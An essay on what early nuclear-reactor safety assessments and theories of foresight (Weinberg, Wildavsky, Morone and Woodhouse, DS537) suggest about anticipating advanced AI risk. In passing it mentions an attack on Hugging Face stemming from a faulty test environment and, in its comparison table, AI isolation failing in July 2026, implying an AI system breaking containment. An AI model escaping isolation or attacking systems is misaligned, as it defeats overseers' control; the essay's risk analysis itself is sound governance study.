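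The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a faulty test environment, which supports Khlaaf's advice about small failures. It does not refute her view of extinction, because breaking into a company is very far from killing everyone. But the risks of early nuclear technology were harder to predict than she suggests. The physicists of the 1940s and 1950s knew the reactions well and still failed to anticipate the effects of xenon at Hanford and lithium in Castle Bravo, and their successors could not say how likely a meltdown was. The lack of a date or a mechanism for a dangerous AI is as good a reason to distrust confident reassurance as it is to distrust confident forecasts of doom.

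Both sides agree that developers don't understand their systems well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should stop trying to make AI more powerful, while Khlaaf concludes that regulators should apply existing methods to existing products. The choice between them depends mostly on whether anyone would still be able to learn from the worst failure after it happened.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison often say that the two technologies are too different. They argue that software is easy to copy, unlike uranium, which is physical and detectable, and that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled the first reactors. They also argue that the bomb's power was clear after Hiroshima, but experts still disagree about what AI could do.

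Hatz accepts these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, and lends respectability to bold proposals for international control, because governments once discussed them seriously. It can also show what would fail. One of the 43 works, by Toby Ord, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Ord concludes that an AI developer should not delay safety research in the hope that secrecy will later give it a long lead.

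Her favourable verdict follows partly from how she chose the works. She included only those that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison worthless were unlikely to be included. Most of the works also concern weapons, treaties and rivalry between states. Only the last of her four groups deals with domestic safety regulation, including that of nuclear power stations, and she describes it as quite optimistic. One proposal in that group would require developers to show that certain risks are below limits fixed in advance. The AEC's informal goal of one in a million was such a limit, and for years nobody could check whether a reactor met it.

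## What the cases show about the arguments for and against foresight

The table compares the main assessments on worst outcome, mechanism, likelihood and safeguards. The last column shows whether the assessment changed what anyone did.

| Case | Worst outcome | Mechanism | Likelihood | Safeguards | Changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1, 1942 | Informal judgement only | Right | No figure | Ample, barely tested | Yes, the group stopped at layer 57 |
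| First large Hanford reactor, 1944 | Not at issue | Missed xenon | No figure | Spare fuel channels worked | Yes, DuPont added the channels |
| Ignition of the atmosphere, 1942–46 | Total, if possible at all | Right, as far as anyone can tell | No figure | None | Perhaps, by removing a reason to stop |
| Reactor Safeguards Committee, 1947–55 | Right about evacuation | Mostly right, wrong about explosions | No figure | Containment, too weak for a Chernobyl | Yes, on sites and containment |
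| BORAX-I, 1954 | Right about the public | Missed the violence of the explosion | No figure | Distance worked | Not at SL-1 |
| Atoms for Peace, 1946–55 | Right in kind, wrong in scale | Right | No figure | Promises failed | No |
| WASH-740, 1957 | Useful range | Left open | Too low for major releases | Failure assumed | No, the liability limit stayed |
| Windscale, before 1957 | No plan for iodine in milk | Learned late | No figure | Filters helped, thermocouples misled | Only filters and procedure |
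| Fermi 1, 1956–66 | Partly worked out | Missed the loose sheet | No figure | Containment and low power worked | No, construction went ahead |
| WASH-1400, 1975 | Too little land | Right about small leaks, weak on operators and floods | Probably too low | Containment did better than expected in 1979 | Not until after Three Mile Island |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024–26 | Argued, untested | Inferred | No figure | Not making them | Yes, work apparently stopped |
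| Advanced AI, to 2026 | In dispute | General warnings | No agreed method | Isolation failed in July 2026 | Some pauses, mostly after incidents |

Assessors did best at judging how bad a reactor accident could be, because they could calculate how much radioactive material a core held. They usually understood the basic mechanism too, but missed details such as xenon or a loose metal sheet. They did worst at judging how likely an accident was. Most gave no figure, WASH-740 underestimated the chance of a major release, and Rasmussen's team probably underestimated the chance of a meltdown.

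An assessment's influence depended little on its accuracy. Fermi's group, DuPont's engineers and the biologists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria could act on their own conclusions. The advisers who warned about Fermi 1 and reactor exports had to persuade officials who wanted to go ahead, and mostly failed.

### Caution without a forecast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for foresight in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nobody would get a second chance after such a disaster, he argued, so trial and error can't work and people must act before the danger appears. This follows almost from the definition, but it shows only that people would need foresight, not whether they can have it. Among the cases in the table, the argument applies only to the atmosphere, mirror bacteria and, if the most worried researchers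 are right, AI. It doesn't apply to reactor accidents, because plenty of people survive them and can learn from them.

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked a more practical question: why had risky civilian technologies caused no catastrophe in the United States? The two political scientists began by assuming that American regulators had botched the job. After studying toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, they concluded that regulators had developed "a surprisingly intelligent process" with five strategies:

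- protect against the possible catastrophe, both by preventing it and by limiting the damage
- assume the worst where the danger is uncertain
- test in advance instead of waiting for experience
- set priorities, because there are too many risks to study them all equally
- learn from mistakes.

None of these requires anyone to know how likely a disaster is, which is what the assessors in the table knew least about.

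Their chapter on reactors shows that the choice of strategy depends on the situation. Engineers could put an early reactor on land far from people or inside a steel sphere. A submarine's crew of about sixty could not leave the ship at sea, it often docked in large cities, and containment was impractical on board. The navy's engineers therefore focused on preventing accidents. They built parts to survive the worst credible conditions instead of average ones, and gave each safety function a backup. By the late 1950s the AEC required both prevention and containment for power stations.

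In these cases, limiting the damage from accidents worked better than trying to prevent them. Distance protected the public at BORAX-I and SL-1, and containment at Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island, although in each case somebody had misjudged how the reactor or its crew would behave. Backups were less dependable because a single cause could disable them together, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Limiting the damage requires only an upper bound on how violent an accident could be, whereas preventing one requires knowing how it might start. The upper bound can be wrong too.

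Morone and Woodhouse's advice is better than their evidence for it. They admit that the good record might be luck, or that some harm might not have appeared yet, since cancers can take decades to develop. By the mid-1980s, American power reactors had run for only about 1,000 reactor-years, too few to rule out a catastrophe every few hundred reactor-years. The book also covers only the United States, and it first appeared in 1986, the year of Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as Lowrance noted in his review, *And Grappling With Its Risks*. But Chernobyl doesn't refute them, because the Soviet reactor lacked the full containment that American regulators required.

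### What people learn from trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against relying on foresight in *Searching for Safety* (1988). A society that forbids every trial until someone proves it harmless, he wrote, also gives up the safety those trials would have produced, because people learn from trials which dangers are real and new technologies often replace more dangerous ones. He preferred resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover, unless people knew both what was coming and what to do about it. He was less opposed to Morone and Woodhouse than this suggests; they thank him in their preface for encouraging them when their project was in difficulty.

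Morone and Woodhouse's own history of pesticides supports him. Soon after farmers began using chemical pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a large share of the bees died. By the 1890s, agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. Learning about DDT took much longer, about 25 years, but Morone and Woodhouse still concluded that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had expected.

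Reactors provide further support, since it is hard to see how anyone would have found the loose sheet in Fermi 1 without running that reactor or a close copy. Caution can also do harm that people easily overlook. If strict rules delay a reactor and a coal plant runs instead, the coal plant's pollution will probably kill more people than the reactor would have.

But Wildavsky's argument assumes that the lessons of a trial reach the people who need them. The lessons of BORAX-I did not reach the crew of SL-1, and those of Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

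Some trials are also too dangerous to learn from. Morone and Woodhouse name four conditions that make trial and error a poor method:

- the trial exposes a very large area or population
- the harm is hard to reverse
- the harm takes years to appear
- there are too many hazards to watch.

A reactor accident meets the first condition and partly meets the second, but people usually notice it quickly. An escaped mirror bacterium might meet the first three. Wildavsky's argument is therefore strongest for trials that are small and easy to contain, such as blowing up a reactor in the desert.

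David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and laws depend on it, and changing it is expensive. He recommended favoring technologies that people can still correct cheaply after they discover a mistake.

Windscale fits this dilemma well, because its operators learned about the energy stored in the graphite only after the piles were running. The American government, however, knew about the weapons risk before it exported any reactors under Atoms for Peace, so that case does not fit. Late control can still have some effect, since the NRC got every American plant to analyse its own risks after Three Mile Island.

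The dilemma is probably less severe when people know how a technology causes harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reports that management tends to be more effective in such cases, even if the technology itself is new. Reactor accidents support this, because fission products were known to be poisonous and engineers could therefore design containment for them. But the spread of nuclear weapons shows that knowing how a technology causes harm is not enough to manage the risk effectively.

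### Questions that experiments can't settle

Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge thought that some questions of fact can be stated in scientific terms but can't be answered by scientific methods, often because the experiment would be absurdly large. He called these questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972).

One of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts sometimes calculated it to be around one in 10 million per reactor-year, but they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Measuring such a rate directly would require running perhaps 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with only one accident expected in that time.

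Weinberg was right that nobody could confirm a rate as low as one in 10 million. But he was too pessimistic about how much could be learned from experience, because the real rate was much higher. Two major releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, are already far too many for so low a rate to be plausible for reactors in general.

His other example concerned small doses of radiation. A yearly dose of 150 millirems, close to the limit then allowed for the public, should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent if the effect is proportional to the dose. Checking this directly with 95 percent confidence would take about eight billion mice. The delayed deaths from Windscale and Chernobyl raise the same problem, so an accident can show how much radioactivity escapes without testing the forecast of deaths.

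A reader replied in a letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. This distinction matters for deciding when to wait. In 1942 nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, but physicists could find out. The Safeguards Committee could not have learned from more research of the same kind whether Hanford's risk was below one in a million.

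Wolf Häfele, who had led West Germany's fast breeder project, applied a similar idea to nuclear power as a whole in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973). He wrote it after public opposition had surprised the industry's promoters. Scientists normally test a hypothesis and correct it. But nuclear plant designers must rely on hypotheses about severe accidents that they dare not test at full scale, so part of the argument for safety always remains hypothetical.

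Häfele's point is correct for a whole power station, but engineers could test many of the parts. They burst fuel rods, melted small cores and measured how quickly steam stops a runaway reaction. Extrapolating from these tests is risky, because a somewhat stronger runaway can cause an explosion where a weaker one was harmless, as the SPERT team found.

Engineers usually respond to such doubts by building things stronger than they expect to need. Weinberg thought this unavoidable for very large machines. A manufacturer can test a full-size jet engine, but nobody builds a trial copy of the Aswan Dam. The dam might last 100 years, so even with a trial copy, it would make little sense to wait for weaknesses to appear before building another.

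Weinberg wanted formal hearings where opposing sides would argue the questions that science could not answer. He acknowledged the legal scholar Harold Green's objection that the public's representatives usually know less than the company's. The unions that opposed Fermi 1 had this problem.

### Licensing a reactor that nobody has run

Regulators face Häfele's problem whenever a company proposes a new type of reactor, such as one cooled by helium or liquid metal. Under the IAEA's existing standards, the developer of an unproven feature must support it with research, tests with specific pass criteria, or experience from similar uses. The developer must also test it as far as practicable before it enters service and monitor it afterwards.

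The agency's draft guide DS537, the IAEA's *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, explains how to do this. Member states had until 1 August 2025 to comment, according to the IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States*. The main steps are these:

1. List what nobody knows about the design, from manufacture to decommissioning, including new ways in which it could fail.
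2. Shorten the list with experiments, prototypes, computer models and data on similar parts in other industries.
3. Vary the uncertain quantities in the calculations to look for a "cliff edge", where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse.
4. Allow for the remaining uncertainty with wider margins, or with a second and different way to do the same job.
5. Run the first plant under tighter limits and with extra inspections, and relax these only when the results justify it.
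6. Ask experts who did not work on the design to check the argument.

Most of these steps would have helped in the earlier cases. The third is to look for the kind of jump that surprised the engineers at BORAX-I. The fourth resembles DuPont's spare fuel channels, and the fifth resembles the slow rise in power that limited the damage at Fermi 1.

The IAEA also warns against applying old categories without thought. A reactor whose fuel is liquid can't have a meltdown in the usual sense, so its designers must work out which other accident would be comparably severe. In some designs the coolant or liquid fuel might freeze, which is not a danger in a water-cooled plant at its normal temperature. An analyst who knew only the history of water-cooled reactors could easily overlook this danger.

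DS537 still relies heavily on judgement. Developers must show "sufficient" margins, which could be disputed in the way that the AEC and its critics disputed "reasonable assurance". Independent reviewers may also be scarce, because the people who understand a new design best usually work for the company that invented it. The IAEA recommends consulting experts from several organisations with related experience and guarding against bias in their opinions. The cautious start is the most valuable part, but it works only if people can switch off or slow down the technology when the results are bad.

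### Can anyone prepare decades ahead?

All the reactor assessments concerned machines that engineers were already building or expected to build soon. In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with advanced AI, asked Jonah Sinick to look into the harder question of whether people could do anything specific and useful about an event several decades away. He reasoned that if they usually can't, improving decision-making in general would be better than researching the safety of future AI.

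The emails published as *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) discuss three possible successes that Muehlhauser and a colleague, Anna Salamon, had listed but not had time to check.

The earliest was Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who calculated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause. Sinick thought the basic science was sound. But Arrhenius greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and expected the warming to be good for humanity. Like many of the nuclear assessors, he predicted nature better than he predicted what people would do.

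The second was the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept his patent secret. Sinick considered this unimpressive, because a source of concentrated energy is obviously dangerous. This is a little unfair to Szilard, because it was not obvious in 1933 that a chain reaction was possible. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had just dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". But the secrecy achieved little, since chemists in Berlin independently discovered fission five years later.

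The third was WASH-1400. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that Rasmussen's team correctly predicted several details of Three Mile Island before any nuclear accident had occurred. The second half of this is wrong, because NRX, Windscale, SL-1 and Fermi 1 had all had accidents by then. Sinick gave the study little weight for other reasons, which he repeated in a post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*:

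- Many people were already worried about reactors.
- The subject was highly specific.
- The study contained a huge number of small predictions instead of a few important ones.

He also noted that Rasmussen's team had not studied the type of reactor at Three Mile Island. The study did mention tidal waves, but he suspected that anyone who credited it with predicting Fukushima was picking one item out of 21 volumes.

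His point about small predictions is the best of these. A study that long will contain a passage to match almost any accident. But the study's warning about small leaks, transients and human error was prominent, and Harold Lewis's review group drew attention to it six months before Three Mile Island, so it can't have been picked out with hindsight.

Sinick's other two reasons for discounting the study are weaker. The NRC could have used the study, but not public worry about reactors, to decide which accidents to train operators for. The study's specificity is hardly a fault, because Muehlhauser had asked whether specific preparation works. A better reason to discount the study is that Rasmussen's team analysed plants that were already running. Their success is some evidence about whether a technology can be assessed before it is expanded, but almost none about whether it can be assessed decades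 before it exists.

Sinick also suggested that if Chernobyl had the same cause as Three Mile Island, it would show that the earlier accident was no fluke. Commenters on his post replied that the causes were completely different, and he thanked one of them for the correction.

### How much must people know first?

Sceptics of early AI safety research sometimes argue that Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays in 1895, would have wasted his time if he had tried to write safety rules for nuclear reactors. They are right about reactors, because Röntgen did not know about fission or about neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932. He could not have guessed that a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down.

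Röntgen could not foresee nuclear reactors, which depended on undiscovered physics, but he could protect himself against a danger he could already measure. He worked behind lead shields, which many other X-ray pioneers neglected to do. Shielding later turned out to be useful for reactors too.

The nuclear cases suggest that the four questions become answerable at different times. Once physicists had discovered fission, they could begin estimating how much energy and radioactive material a reactor would produce, and those amounts set a limit on the worst outcome. In 1946, four years after the first reactor ran, the Acheson-Lilienthal report sorted nuclear activities into safe and dangerous ones. Engineers needed a design before they could identify most of the ways a reactor might fail, and they needed thousands of reactor-years of operation to estimate roughly how often it would fail.

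Analysis can be worthwhile long before anyone can estimate a probability, provided it identifies a precaution that would help under several different guesses about the danger. Building on an empty site was one such precaution. The Safeguards Committee did not know which accident to expect from the Materials Testing Reactor, but it knew the AEC should not build it at the planned site just outside Chicago, and the AEC moved it to Idaho. When people cannot yet identify such a precaution, they can do little except investigate the danger and keep their options open.

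### The limits of one example

Nuclear power is a single technology, and it was unusually easy to predict in one respect, because every uranium-235 nucleus has the same properties. Weinberg contrasted atoms with people, who vary and make conscious choices, and doubted that social scientists would ever predict individual behaviour as well as physicists predict atoms. Many of the mistakes in the table concern people, such as a soldier who lifts a rod too far or a government that interprets the word "peaceful" in its own way. A technology whose dangers depend mostly on how people use it would probably be harder to assess than a reactor.

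The table's twelve rows are also not independent tests. Edward Teller worked on the ignition of the atmosphere, chaired the Safeguards Committee and helped write the Geneva paper, and the AEC was behind about half the cases. A single mistaken habit of thought could therefore have affected several rows.

Hindsight distorts the choice of cases as well, because people remember warnings that came true and tend to forget the others. Sinick, posting as JonahS, announced his project on the forum LessWrong in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), which included a list of long-range predictions. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that many of them were famous because they had been prescient or influential, so the share of successes on the list meant almost nothing. He thought comparing the successes with the failures could still be informative.

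Some early warnings about nuclear power described accidents that did not happen. In 1965 the ACRS warned that a reactor's pressure vessel might burst and break the containment, which has never happened at a power station. Its members also feared that melted fuel in a fast breeder might collapse into a new critical mass, but it did not do so at Fermi 1. These may not have been false alarms, though. The AEC tightened its guidelines for pressure vessels after the warning, and when a precaution like this prevents an accident, the prediction that prompted it looks wrong.

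Even a prediction's reputation can be misleading. In their emails, Muehlhauser and Sinick discuss *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book known for predicting that the world would run out of resources. Sinick dismissed it at first, partly because its authors were young and seemed to have ignored that one resource can replace another. Two weeks later he read most of it and changed his mind. The book discusses substitution at length, makes few firm predictions and qualifies them carefully.

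How far the nuclear cases apply to another technology depends on which features the two share. In MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, Muehlhauser and Sinick look for historical cases that resemble the invention of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in six ways:

1. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult cooperation between countries.
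4. Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit the whole world.

Early reactor accidents clearly match only the second and fourth items on this list. They threatened a region, and one country could do a great deal about them by itself. The spread of nuclear weapons also matches the third item and comes closer to the sixth, so by this list Atoms for Peace is a better comparison than any reactor accident.
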